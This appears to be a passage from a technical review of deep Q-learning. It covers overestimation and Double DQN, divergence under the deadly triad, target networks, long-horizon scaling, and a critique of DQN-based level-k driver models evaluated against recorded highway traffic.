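A DQN uses the highest value in the target network, 31, so its target is −1 + 0.975 × 31 = 29.2. Double DQN selects accelerating because it has the highest value in the main network, but uses the target network's value for it, 29, so its target is 27.3. With the same two networks, the Double DQN target is never higher than the DQN target.

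The correction is only partial because the target network is an older copy of the main network and shares many of its errors. Immediately after each refresh, the two networks are identical, so the two targets are the same.

### The Atari experiments of 2015

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver compared DQN and Double DQN on 49 Atari games, training each network for 200 million frames. They compared the average predicted value during training with the discounted rewards that the trained network collected. DQN overestimated in all 49 games, although the games were deterministic. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores dropped as its predictions rose to extreme levels. Double DQN was much more stable in both, which suggests that overestimation caused the drops.

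The scores below are scaled so that random play is 0 percent and a human tester is 100 percent. The second test started each game from positions a human expert had reached, so that a network could not succeed by repeating a memorised sequence.

| Test | DQN | Double DQN | Double DQN, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual starts, median | 93.5% | 114.7% | not tested |
| Usual starts, mean | 241.1% | 330.3% | not tested |
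| Human starts, median | 47.5% | 88.4% | 116.7% |
| Human starts, mean | 122.0% | 273.1% | 475.2% |

The tuned version refreshed the target network a third as often, explored less and had a slightly different output layer, so its extra gain has several possible causes. In the untuned comparison, only the learning target differed, so the effect of that change is easier to isolate.

Reducing the bias helped overall, but results varied widely between games. The score in Road Runner rose from 233 to 617 percent, while in Centipede it fell from 63 to 21 percent. In Pong, DQN played optimally despite slightly overestimating its values.

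### Deep Double Q-learning

Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, went back to the original idea and trained two value functions. In their main design, one network has two output layers with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and each has its own target copy. The target for the first is

$$y_1 = r + \gamma\,Q\left(o',\ \arg\max_b Q(o',b;w_1^-);\ w_2^-\right)$$

The target for the second value function swaps the two sets of weights. At each update, the program draws a separate batch of transitions for each value function, so they learn from partly different data. The player acts on the average of their estimates.

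Nagarajan and colleagues tested the method on 57 Atari games with five training runs per game. Double DQN still overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. The new method reduced the overestimation in 42 games and performed better in 47. They also tried giving the two value functions less in common. The scores in this table are averages over the middle half of all runs:

| Design | Score compared with Double DQN | Bias |
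|---|---|---|
| Shared network, two output layers | 31% higher | usually positive |
| Shared image layers, separate later layers | 32% higher | lower, often negative |
| Two separate networks | 23% higher | lowest, often negative |

They then ran a smaller test on 11 games in which each value function had its own replay memory. This reduced the bias further, but the version with two separate networks played much worse. Splitting the data makes the errors more independent but leaves each network with less to learn from.

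The main design updates its networks half as often as Double DQN, which might by itself slow the build-up of bias. Nagarajan and colleagues tested this by doubling the number of updates, and the method still overestimated less than Double DQN. Halving the updates in Double DQN did not improve its scores. The gain therefore seems to come from training two value functions, at least in Atari.

### The opposite error

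Double Q-learning tends to underestimate when the actions have different true values. Suppose the best next action is worth 38 and another is worth 37.05. If errors in the first table cause the worse action to be selected 30 percent of the time, the second table's estimate will average 0.7 × 38 + 0.3 × 37.05 = 37.7. This average cannot exceed 38, whatever the errors, because no action is worth more.

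Wagenbach and Sabatelli found underestimation in all three of their tasks. Double Q-learning underestimated values by 7.22 in the grid world and 0.080 in blackjack, and the network version underestimated them by 132 in CartPole. The blackjack player tended to stop drawing cards too early. A driver who undervalues lane changes could likewise stay behind a slow lorry when there is plenty of room to pass.

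Bootstrapping also passes underestimates back to earlier decisions, as *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) notes, and this can trap the learner. Ren and colleagues give an example with two states and a discount factor of 0.99. In the first state, staying earns 1.1 per step, while leaving earns 1 and leads to a second state that earns 1 per step forever. The first state is worth 110 and the second 100. The errors are at most 1, so the learner should easily learn that staying is better.

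But suppose the current estimate for the first state is only 100.16. The target for staying is then 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.16 = 100.26, and the target for leaving is 100. With errors of up to 1, the learner selects staying only 62 percent of the time. The average of the two targets, weighted by how often it selects them, is again 100.16, so the estimate does not change on average. Ren and colleagues compare such points to saddle points in optimisation, where progress can stall but the learner may eventually escape. A slightly faster lane is similar because its advantage is small at each step and becomes large only over a long drive.

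Whether overestimation or underestimation is worse depends on the problem. In *Maxmin Q-learning*, Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020) built a small problem in which one action earns nothing and the other leads to eight options with very random rewards. When those options were worth 0.1 on average, ordinary Q-learning found the best policy fastest, because overestimation encouraged it to try them, while double Q-learning settled on a worse policy. When they were worth −0.1, double Q-learning was fastest. Trying a doubtful option has little consequence in a training simulator, so some optimism may be useful there, but it becomes a problem if it remains in the finished driver.

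### Methods that tune the bias

Maxmin Q-learning lets the designer choose how much bias to accept. It trains $N$ value functions, takes the lowest of their estimates for each action, and then takes the highest of those:

$$y = r + \gamma\,\max_b\ \min_{i=1,\dots,N} Q^i(o',b)$$

Lan and colleagues extended Thrun and Schwartz's formula to this target. For seven equally good actions and a discount factor of 0.975, it gives:

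| Value functions | Bias in one target | Total if repeated at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary Q-learning) | +0.73$e$ | +29$e$ |
| 2 | +0.35$e$ | +14$e$ |
| 3 | +0.09$e$ | +4$e$ |
| 4 | −0.09$e$ | −4$e$ |
| 8 | −0.45$e$ | −18$e$ |

The bias changes sign between three and four value functions. In practice the right number is harder to find, because the actions are seldom equally good and dividing the same experience among more value functions makes the errors in each one larger. Schmitt-Förster and Sutter (2024), in *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging*, report that Maxmin generally needs many value functions to remove the overestimation.

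Averaged-DQN instead averages the values from several older target networks. Averaging four independent estimates halves the typical error, and the bias shrinks with it. But Lan and colleagues point out that averaging a finite number of estimates never removes the bias completely, because the average of several positive biases is still positive. Schmitt-Förster and Sutter combine averaging with an adjustable deduction from the estimates. They prove that values stored in a table still converge to the correct ones if the deduction shrinks to zero during training.

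Clipped double Q-learning uses the lower of two value estimates. REDQ, an ensemble method, trains many value functions and takes the minimum over a random few of them at each update. Li, Wang and colleagues use recorded driving as a reference. Their method pushes down the estimated values of the policy's actions, but eases off once an estimate falls below the return that the recorded vehicle obtained from that point. This guards against both overestimation and underestimation, although the recorded return is a useful reference only if the recorded driving was reasonably good.

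### Measuring the bias

The bias is the difference between the value a network predicts and the return the driver then obtains. Nagarajan and colleagues measure it as follows:

1. Pause training and let the player choose the action with the highest value almost every time.
2. Record the predicted value of every action it takes.
3. When the episode is over, add up the discounted rewards that followed each action.
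4. Subtract the average return from the average prediction.

A positive result means overestimation. *QSIM* (2026) made the same kind of comparison in games where several players learn together and found that a standard method built up a large positive bias.

In a highway simulation, correct values will look too high if episodes stop after 100 steps but the values are defined for an endless road. A driver in the open lane with 40 steps left will collect a discounted return of 25.5, so a correct value of 40 will appear to be 14.5 too high. Running the simulation for another 200 steps reduces the missing part to less than 1 percent. Random actions cause a similar problem. Q-learning estimates the value of always taking the best action from the next step on, so a driver who uses Boltzmann exploration will earn less than predicted even if every value is correct.

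An overall average can also hide the errors that matter most, because tight gaps make up a tiny share of all decisions and the usual procedure covers only the actions the driver chooses. A simulator can cover the missing cases by placing the driver next to gaps of different sizes, forcing it to move in, and letting it drive normally afterwards. The average return over many repetitions can then be compared with the prediction for each gap size.

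Driving studies seldom publish such comparisons, even when they adopt a correction. *Interactive Double Deep Q-network* (2025), for example, uses double and clipped double targets to reduce overestimation in automated driving. In *ReBound* (2026), one of the few studies to examine the accuracy of the values, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya trained a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast around a track. After a collision, the car backs away from the wall and carries on, but the conventional target treats the collision as the end and leaves out all later rewards, which makes the values near a collision too low. Counting those rewards but ignoring the time lost in recovery makes the values too high. Honda and colleagues discount the later rewards by the actual recovery time, which reduced the value errors near collisions in simulation and produced a faster car.

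The car in this experiment chooses its speed and steering from a continuous range, and the errors the researchers corrected come from the way the target handles collisions. The experiment shows that a driving study can measure value errors close to a crash, but it does not show how much taking the maximum inflates the values of a highway DQN with seven actions.

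## Divergence: when value estimates feed on themselves

Overestimation often levels off, but updating a network's value estimate can also raise the target for that estimate. If the target rises by more than the estimate does, the error grows. The estimates then diverge, moving further from any correct answer as training continues.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the deadly triad. A DQN has all three. Off-policy learning matters because training may then seldom correct the values that the targets rely on.

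### Two states and one weight

Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) explain the mechanism in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* with an example from a 1997 paper by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy. The example has two states, and every reward is zero, so the correct values are zero. A linear function with a single weight $w$ gives the first state a value of $w$ and the second a value of $2w$. In the version used here, the first state leads to the second, which leads to itself.

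Suppose training updates only the first state. With a discount factor of 0.975 and a step size of 0.1, the update is

$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(0 + 0.975 \times 2w - w) = 1.095\,w$$

The weight starts at 1 and grows to about 93 after 50 updates and 8,700 after 100. The target is always 1.95 times the value being updated, so the value never reaches it.

Removing any one part of the triad stops the growth:

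- **A table instead of a shared weight.** The two values are now separate. If they start at 1 and 2, the first rises to 1.95 and stops.
- **Observed returns instead of bootstrapping.** The target is the actual return, which is 0, and each update multiplies $w$ by 0.9.
- **On-policy updates.** Training now updates the second state as often as the driver is in it, and each of these updates multiplies $w$ by 0.99. In an episode with one step in the first state and 20 in the second, $w$ shrinks by about 10 percent.

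Updating both states equally often does not prevent divergence, because 1.095 × 0.99 is more than 1. It takes ten updates of the second state to undo one update of the first.

Something similar could happen to the value estimates for a driver beside a gap. The target for moving in assumes that the driver will then accelerate, because accelerating has the highest estimated value. If nearly all the drivers in the replay memory braked instead, training keeps raising the estimated value of moving in, which also raises that of accelerating because the two share weights. The memory contains little data on what happens after a driver accelerates.

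Leemon Baird had published a larger example in 1995. It has more weights than states, and a linear function can represent the correct values exactly, yet the weights diverge when training updates every state equally often. So divergence can have causes other than a network that is too small. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that on-policy data makes the values of a fixed policy converge when the function is linear, but they also found a nonlinear function that diverges even with on-policy data.

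### When updates contract

An update is a contraction if it always brings two different sets of estimates closer together by at least a fixed proportion. Repeating it then leads to a single answer. Joshua Achiam, Ethan Knight and Pieter Abbeel worked out in 2019 when Q-learning with a network has this property. Let $K_{ij}$ be the effect on value $i$ of a small update to value $j$, and let $\rho_j$ be the share of updates that go to $j$. For small enough steps, the update contracts if every value $i$ satisfies

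$$(1+\gamma)\sum_{j \neq i} |K_{ij}|\,\rho_j \;<\; (1-\gamma)\,K_{ii}\,\rho_i$$

The left side measures the side effects on a value from updates to other values, and the right side measures the direct effect of updating the value itself. A table has no side effects, so the condition holds as long as training updates every entry. With a discount factor of 0.975, the side effects on a value must add up to less than 1.3 percent of the direct effect.

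A network that generalises usefully will rarely meet this condition. In the earlier worked update, the value of moving left rose more at a gap the driver had never encountered than at the one it had visited. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a network that fails it may still converge.

### What freezing the target changes

With a target network, the target in the two-state example stays at $1.95\,w^-$, where $w^-$ is the weight at the last refresh, and $w$ approaches it without overshooting. If the network is refreshed every 50 updates, $w$ grows 1.945-fold between refreshes, compared with 93-fold over 50 updates without a target network. It still grows more than 100-fold after seven refreshes, or 350 updates. Keeping the target network frozen for longer limits growth to at most 1.95-fold per refresh, but ten refreshes at that rate multiply $w$ by almost 800.

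Proofs of convergence with a target network have therefore usually needed further changes to the algorithm or extra assumptions. *Geometrically Averaged Hard Target Updates for Linear Q-Learning* (2026) lists earlier results that also limit the weights or values, penalise large weights, or assume a network with far more parameters than it needs. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) analyses the target updates without truncating the values. The two-state example shows that no such analysis can guarantee stability in every case.

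*The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (2026) suggests refreshing the target network as soon as the main network fits its current targets accurately enough, instead of after a fixed number of steps. This could avoid wasted updates and premature refreshes, but it would not help in the two-state example, where a perfect fit gives the full 1.95-fold growth.

### Soft divergence in Atari games

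These examples are contrived, and DQNs often learn successfully. To find out how often the triad causes trouble in practice, van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN variants on 57 Atari games. They tried 336 combinations of settings, each three times per game, for a total of 57,456 runs of about 20 million frames. They varied four things:

1. **The target.** They used plain Q-learning without a target network, the usual DQN target, Double DQN, and an "inverse" Double DQN. The inverse version selects the next action with the target network but takes its value from the main network, so it reduces overestimation without freezing the values.
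2. **The number of real rewards** before the estimated value: 1, 3 or 10.
3. **Replay.** They used uniform sampling and three strengths of prioritisation, with and without a correction for the uneven sampling.
4. **Network size.** The last hidden layer had between 64 and 512 units.

Rewards were between −1 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so no correct value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in magnitude. Van Hasselt and colleagues call it soft divergence when an estimate exceeds this limit.

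None of the runs grew until the numbers overflowed. But 61 percent of the runs with plain Q-learning showed soft divergence, and estimates often rose quickly to over a million before falling back below 100. The other settings mattered too:

| Change | Plain Q-learning | Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 10 real rewards | 94% fell to 21% | also fell |
| From small to larger networks | 53% rose to 67% | about 10% throughout |
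| From uniform to strongly prioritised replay | 52% rose to 77% | 2% rose to 23% |

Inverse Double DQN showed soft divergence in 33 percent of runs, so reducing overestimation helps even when the targets move. The two methods that took their values from a target network were the most stable. One of them was standard DQN, which still overestimates, so freezing the values seems to have helped more than correcting the overestimation.

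A delay alone cannot explain this stability. The program refreshed the target network every 10,000 frames, or about 2,000 times per run, and growth of 1.95-fold per refresh would have caused an overflow long before the run ended. When Van Hasselt and colleagues added one more adjustable parameter to the two-state example, the values first grew and then returned to zero. A large network has many such parameters, which may be why its estimates can recover.

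They had expected larger networks to diverge less, because more flexible networks should behave more like tables. With plain Q-learning, larger networks diverged more, although they still scored higher. Prioritised replay is more worrying for driving because, while it can show the network more crashes, it also makes the training data differ more from what the driver normally encounters.

Runs with impossible values generally scored worse. Some still did fairly well with values around 1,000, probably because the ranking of the actions stayed roughly correct. The best configuration used plain Q-learning with ten-step returns, uniform replay and a large network. Longer returns can apparently make up for the lack of a target network, at least over 20 million frames.

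### Reading the training curves

Not every unstable run diverges, and the causes call for different remedies. Four patterns are worth telling apart:

| Pattern | Predicted values | Reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded growth | Keep rising, roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic scale | Usually collapses |
| Temporary inflation | Rise beyond the possible range, then fall back | Often low at first, then may recover |
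| Oscillation | Swing up and down, often within the possible range | Swings as the policy switches back and forth |
| Forgetting | Steady on average, but wrong in situations missing from recent data | Steady until such a situation comes up |

Stopping a run early can make temporary inflation look like unbounded growth. Forgetting may not appear in the average curves. To detect it, a designer can keep a fixed set of rare situations, such as a lorry braking hard at 15 metres, and record the network's values for them throughout training.

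The upper limit for detecting impossible values should be based on the highest possible reward, not the largest penalty. Suppose a designer uses Albaba and Yildiz's reward with weights of 10,000 on crashes, 5 on speed, and 1 each on headway and effort. The highest reward in one step is 5 × 0.5 + 1 = 3.5, so no correct value can exceed 3.5 × 40 = 140. A limit based on the largest penalty would be about 400,000, so an impossible estimate of 5,000 would go undetected.

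Many bad estimates fall within even the tighter limit. If the open lane is worth 40, an estimate of 69 is badly wrong but well within the possible range.

### Training without a target network or a large memory

Target networks delay learning, and a large replay memory takes up space and time. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) introduced a parallelised Q-network (PQN) that uses neither. PQN runs many copies of the environment at once and trains on the newest transitions from all of them. The copies are in different situations at any moment, so the training data are varied without a store of old experience.

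PQN gets its stability mainly from layer normalisation. For each observation, this subtracts a layer's average output from each unit's output and divides the result by the spread of the outputs. This keeps the overall size of the signal within a fixed limit for every observation. In the two-state example, $w$ grows because the feature is twice as large in the second state. If the features were the same size, an update of the first state would multiply $w$ by 0.9975 instead of 1.095. A real network can still tell the states apart by the pattern of outputs across its units.

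Gallici and colleagues proved that layer normalisation can make learning converge even with off-policy data. They split the possible instability into a part caused by the network's nonlinearity and a part caused by off-policy data. With layer normalisation, the first part shrinks towards zero as the layer gets wider. The second part has an upper limit that does not depend on the data, and a small penalty on large weights is enough to cancel it. The proof requires a sufficiently wide network and shrinking step sizes. It guarantees only that the weights settle where the average update is zero, and the value estimates there can still be wrong.

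The experiments support the theory fairly well. On Baird's example, layer normalisation with a small weight penalty stopped the divergence, and most of the effect came from the normalisation. PQN reached human-level scores on 40 of 57 Atari games. It matched the median score of Rainbow, a 2018 agent that combines several improvements to DQN, about 50 times faster. Adding a memory of a million transitions left the final scores unchanged and made training take six times as long.

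However, PQN's targets blend estimated values with longer runs of real rewards, and it performed much worse with purely one-step targets, so it does not show that one-step Q-learning is stable on its own. PQN also did poorly in games that need a lot of exploration. Other researchers have since used it as a standard value-based method, for example in *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) and *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026).

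Traffic simulation suits this approach because one computer can run many roads at once. With 128 roads, a crash that happens once in 500,000 driving steps would occur about every 3,900 rounds. But PQN discards its transitions after a few updates, so later updates could overwrite what the network learned from one crash before the next occurs. We would need to test on rare situations whether parallel roads make up for the missing replay memory, since Atari scores are weak evidence about such situations.

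### Does Q-learning scale to long horizons?

Estimates can also become inaccurate over a long sequence of decisions without growing out of control. Seohong Park argues in the 2025 essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable* that current Q-learning does not readily extend to problems with more than about 100 meaningful decisions, even with more data and computing power. Every target contains an error from the next estimate, and these errors accumulate as values are passed back to the first decision. Park notes that the best-known successes of reinforcement learning, in board games and language models, did not rely on one-step Q-learning.

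Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, show how this can happen while the training loss looks small. Let $e_t$ be the difference between the value at step $t$ and the reward plus the next value. Without discounting, the error in the value at step $t$ is exactly the sum of these differences up to the end:

$$Q_t - Q_t^{\text{correct}} = e_t + e_{t+1} + \dots + e_{H-1}$$

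where $H$ is the number of steps. The training loss measures only the individual differences. If each is about 0.1, the loss is 0.01, but the error in the first value depends on how they add up:

| Length of the task | Random, independent differences | All in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps, no discounting | 1.0 | 10 |
| 4,096 steps, no discounting | 6.4 | 410 |
| Endless road, discount factor 0.975 | 0.45 | 4 |

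Discounting limits the total, as Xu and colleagues also note. Random differences of this size would usually not change the choice of the driver stuck behind another car, even though that driver's best action is ahead by only 0.95. Differences in the same direction could reverse the choice if they affected one action more than the other.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested the argument on a simulated combination lock in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*. At each step of the lock, the correct one of two actions moves the player forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. On locks with up to 4,096 steps, they compared a DQN that used one real reward per target with a DQN that used 64. The two versions' values differed from their targets by similar amounts, but the one-step version's values were much further from the correct values. A bigger network, a lower learning rate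 and slower target updates helped little or not at all.

They also trained standard methods on simulated robot tasks with up to a billion recorded transitions, about a thousand times the usual amount. No standard method solved all four tasks. Using several real rewards per target improved results on many of them, which is good evidence that task length was a large part of the problem.

Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026), in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, found runaway value estimates in a maze that takes a simulated humanoid thousands of steps to cross. All rewards were −1 or 0, so no correct value could be positive. Yet in 14 of 15 runs of the one-step method, the average estimate rose above 900. The method never reached the goal in any of the five versions of the task.

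#### Longer targets and their costs

Using more real rewards per target reduces how often the learner relies on its own estimates, but the target then depends more on the driver's later actions. If a driver makes a good lane change and then brakes hard as an experiment, the penalty for braking lowers the three-step target for the lane change. In the maze, Abraham and colleagues reached a success rate of 38.4 percent with four real rewards per target and 6.1 percent with 64. On the combination lock, Xu and colleagues found that even a small share of wrong actions in the data ruined the 64-step method.

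Two newer methods try to keep the advantages of long targets. Xu and colleagues extend a target past a recorded action only if the network's value estimate for that action is at least as high as for any of several alternatives. Their method succeeded in 74 percent of attempts on a set of robot tasks, compared with 49 percent for a fixed eight-step target. Yet 77 percent of its targets covered only one step and none covered more than six, so choosing which targets to extend mattered more than making them long.

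Abraham and colleagues keep the one-step target and add a penalty when values contradict a recorded sequence. Acting as well as possible cannot be worse than following the recorded actions for a while and acting well afterwards, so over $n$ steps the correct values satisfy

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) \ \ge\ E\left[r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n} + \gamma^n \max_b Q^*(s_{t+n},b)\right]$$

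A second penalty lowers later values when they imply that a recorded sequence did better than the best action at an earlier step. With sequences of 64 steps, the method reached 75.7 percent in the maze and kept the values within the possible range.

The inequality holds on average, but each penalty uses a single recorded sequence. Suppose entering a tight gap leads to a return of 38 nine times out of ten and −50 otherwise, for an expected return of 29.2. The successful attempts can push the estimate above 29.2, and no matching penalty lowers it after a crash. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this bias. Their method still did at least as well as one-step learning when they added random noise to the robots' actions, but a rare crash caused by another driver is a harsher test than small amounts of noise.

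Another option is to choose a sequence of several actions at once. According to *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026), the accumulated error then scales with $1/(1-\gamma^h)$ instead of $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $h$ is the number of actions in the sequence. With five actions and a discount factor of 0.975, the factor falls from 40 to 8.4. But a driver with seven possible actions would have $7^5$ = 16,807 sequences to choose from, and it could not respond if another car cut in halfway through.

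Ignoring distant rewards is riskier. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) describes a problem in which a greedy action earns 1 at every step but leads to a large penalty just beyond the period the learner considers. The learner chooses the greedy action no matter how much data it has. Tailgating could have the same structure. A multi-step target that ends with an estimated value avoids this failure if the estimate is accurate.

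#### The case that it does scale

*Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) reports that small experiments can be used to predict how much data and computing power larger ones will need to reach a given performance. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) extends this work to how to balance a larger network against more updates per transition. These findings are compatible with Park's, because predictable improvement on a given task does not imply that the same method can solve a task ten times as long, and the 2025 scaling study used relatively small models.

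The newer methods weaken the pessimistic case more directly, because they still learn from bootstrapped values and succeed on tasks with thousands of steps. Park made his claim about the algorithms of 2025 and expected better ones to be possible. His criticism of plain one-step targets has held up well, but rejecting Q-learning in general would now go too far.

The discount factor affects both how far ahead a highway driver plans and how much error can accumulate in its value estimates. At 0.975, a reward 200 decisions away counts for only 0.6 percent of its value, so the driver will hardly prepare for an exit that far ahead, but errors in the same direction can add up to no more than 40 times the error of a single step. At 0.999, the same reward counts for 82 percent, but the errors can add up to 1,000 times that of a single step. If Park is right about current methods, it would be safer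 to let one policy choose the lane or exit and another handle the next few moves. If the newer methods work as well in traffic as they do for robots, a single network could plan the whole approach. It is unclear whether they will, because the robots did not have to predict other drivers.

Designers of simulated traffic can also use on-policy methods, which avoid the off-policy part of the triad by training on what the current driver does. These methods need new driving data, which a simulator can produce easily. Many robots lack this option because new data are hard to collect. Park wants Q-learning to scale mainly because it can reuse old data in such settings.

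## What deep Q-networks achieved in simulated traffic

Albaba and Yildiz used a DQN to train level-1, level-2 and level-3 drivers, then compared them with thousands of recorded drivers on two Californian highways. They released the study in 2020 and published the journal version in 2021. Their best drivers resembled the recorded ones far more than random choices did, but the test they used was lenient. Later experiments reached very low collision rates in simulation, often with the help of fixed safety rules.

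### Training the highway drivers

At each level, Albaba and Yildiz trained a binned driver, which received only the three categories of distance and relative speed, and a continuous driver, which received the measured values. Each drove on the five-lane, 600-metre ring with up to 125 other cars and observed at most nine of them.

The training targets use the ordinary maximum rather than Double DQN, so they do not counteract overestimation of action values. Over the 5,000 episodes of up to 100 steps each, the average reward rose and then levelled off in both versions, and did so faster in the continuous one.

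The replay memory held only 2,000 transitions, which also partly defeated an attempt to show the driver more varied traffic. Albaba and Yildiz cut the number of surrounding cars from 125 to 100 after 1,300 episodes and raised it back to 125 after 3,800. Within 2,000 steps of the second change, the memory held no transitions from the thinner traffic. For most of the last 1,200 episodes, the network therefore trained only on dense traffic and could forget what it had learned at the lower density.

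For the crash tests, Albaba and Yildiz put each driver in traffic one level below its own. They varied the number of cars from 75 to 125 in steps of five and ran 100 episodes of 100 seconds at each density. Their drivers crashed much less often than those in earlier level-k studies. They attribute this to their drivers' wider view, since drivers in the earlier studies observed at most five cars.

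That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and it assumes that the runs were long enough to measure rare crashes. They did not train a table on the nine-car problem or a network on the five-car problem, so the improvement could come from the extra cars, the network, or other differences between the simulations. Training a five-car network, which would have taken about 20 hours per level, would have shown how much the extra cars contribute.

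### Comparison with recorded drivers

The recordings cover 2,168 drivers on US-101 during 15 minutes of a morning and 1,835 drivers on I-80 during 15 minutes of an evening. Both highways have more than five lanes, so Albaba and Yildiz counted cars in the extra lanes as being in the fifth. They had used the US-101 data to choose the distance categories and the strength of each action, but not to train the simulated drivers. They did not use the I-80 data in the design at all, so I-80 is the more independent test.

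They scored the simulated drivers against one recorded driver at a time:

1. Group the recorded driver's decisions by observation, and calculate how often the driver took each of the seven actions in each one.
2. Keep only the observations that occurred at least three times for that driver, or at least five times in a stricter version.
3. For each of these, use a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the recorded frequencies with the simulated driver's probabilities.
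4. Calculate the percentage of observations in which the test does not reject the simulated driver.

The final score is the average over all recorded drivers.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test lists the actions in a fixed order and adds up their probabilities from the top of the list. If $H(x)$ is the running total for the simulated driver and $S(x)$ is the running total for the recorded one, the test measures the largest gap between them:

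$$D = \max_x |H(x) - S(x)|$$

It then calculates the chance of a gap at least this large if the recorded actions came from the simulated driver's probabilities. Albaba and Yildiz reject the match if this chance is below 5 percent.

Albaba and Yildiz used a random policy that gives all seven actions equal probability as a benchmark. The table shows the percentage of observations in which each policy passed. The figures for the random policy follow from the leads they report.

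| Data | Continuous DQN | Binned DQN | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-101, at least 3 visits | 76.7% | 40.2% | 34.0% |
| US-101, at least 5 visits | 72.7% | 34.8% | 20.5% |
| I-80, at least 3 visits | 71.5% | 46.4% | 14.9% |
| I-80, at least 5 visits | 64.5% | 41.9% | 6.3% |

Albaba and Yildiz summarise the US-101 result as a match of up to 77 percent and a performance 52 percent better than the random policy. The 52 is a difference in percentage points, 72.7 minus 20.5. The continuous driver passed about three and a half times as often as the random policy. The 77 percent comes from a version of the test that requires only three visits, while the 52-point lead comes from one that requires five.

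On US-101, at three visits, the binned driver beat random choice by only 6 points, and switching to measured values added another 36. On I-80, the binned driver beat random choice by 32 points, and measured values added 25. The binned driver's lead was larger on I-80 mostly because the random policy's score fell by more than half.

The binned driver receives the same kind of coarse information as a table, so its weak result on US-101 suggests that coarse observations seriously limited realism. This indirectly supports the network, which can use measured values, but it is little evidence of whether a network is better than a table when both receive the same categories.

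### How much a match proves

Failing to reject a match is weak evidence of one when the recorded driver has been in a situation only a few times. Suppose the recorded driver took the same action on all three visits, and the simulated driver takes that action with a probability of 40 percent. Three out of three would then happen $0.4^3$ = 6.4 percent of the time, which is above the 5 percent threshold, so the simulated driver passes. If the recorded driver took the same action on all five of five visits, a probability of 55 percent is still enough to pass. All three policies scored lower when Albaba and Yildiz required five visits, as expected if poor matches pass more easily with small samples.

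The result can also depend on the order of the actions in the list. In the earlier case, where the recorded driver took one action on all three visits, the random policy fails the test if that action is first in the list, because a gap this large then has a probability of 0.6 percent. If the same action is fourth, the probability is at least 37 percent, and the random policy passes. Accelerations have a natural order, but a lane change has no obvious place in it.

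Albaba and Yildiz also report how far apart the probabilities are, using the mean absolute error:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|p(x_i) - q(x_i)\right|$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the two sets of probabilities and $n$ is the number of actions. The absolute differences between $p$ and $q$ can add up to at most 2, when no action has a nonzero probability in both sets. With seven actions, the mean absolute error cannot exceed 2/7, or about 0.29. Yet the averages in the summary tables run from 0.22 to 0.71 for observations that passed and from 1.42 to 1.63 for those that failed.

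The errors were most likely not divided by seven, since all the figures are below 2. If so, the continuous driver's error of 0.71 on US-101 means that it and the recorded drivers put about 36 percent of their probability on different actions, even where the test found a match. The figure for the binned driver is 25 percent. The continuous driver passed the test much more often, but its matches were less close.

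The tables give one score for the level-k drivers as a group, but Albaba and Yildiz do not explain how they combined the three levels. If they counted a match with any level as a success, the level-k drivers had three chances to succeed, while the random policy had one.

They also do not explain how they handled the continuous driver. The random policy's score is the same in both comparisons, so they probably grouped the recorded decisions into the same categories each time. But the continuous driver has no single set of probabilities for a category, because it can act differently at 12 metres than at 26.

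The random policy is an easy benchmark to beat. Albaba and Yildiz chose it because a benchmark needs probabilities for the same seven actions. A policy that chose each action as often as the recorded drivers did on average, whatever the observation, would also meet that requirement and be much harder to beat. Comparing the level-k drivers with it would show whether they respond to the traffic around them the way people do, or just accelerate and brake about as often.

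Even so, the continuous driver beat random choice by 43 to 58 points. The test's leniency can't fully explain this large lead, because the random policy was scored on the same test. The results are reasonable evidence that the continuous drivers capture something about individual human decisions.

They are much weaker evidence about sequences of decisions, because the test treats each decision separately. A simulated driver could brake and accelerate as often as a person does but switch between the two every second. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that future models could learn from recorded interactions how deeply different drivers reason. They also call for tests of whether game-theoretic drivers still behave realistically when traffic conditions change.

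### Drivers who switch between levels

In *Act to Reason*, Köprülü and Yıldız (2021) used a simulated motorway entrance to measure how level-k drivers cope with traffic they did not train in. They also trained a driver that can switch levels while driving.

The simulated road has one main lane, 305 metres long, and an on-ramp with a 145-metre stretch where cars can merge. Köprülü and Yıldız took typical speeds and gaps from the I-80 recordings. The driver observes the car ahead of it and the nearest cars ahead and behind in the other lane. It also observes its own speed and lane and the distance to the end of the merging area.

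Köprülü and Yıldız first used a DQN to train level-1, level-2 and level-3 drivers. They then trained another DQN whose three actions are those levels. Every half second, this network chooses a level, and the policy for that level chooses whether to accelerate, brake or merge. They trained the resulting driver, which they call a dynamic level-k driver, in traffic where each surrounding car had a randomly chosen level from 0 to 3.

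The networks, like those of Albaba and Yildiz, used the ordinary maximum in their targets, but their replay memory held 50,000 transitions, 25 times as many. Each driver trained for about 6,000 episodes with 4 to 28 cars on the road. Training took an hour and a half for the level-1 driver and about three hours for each of the others.

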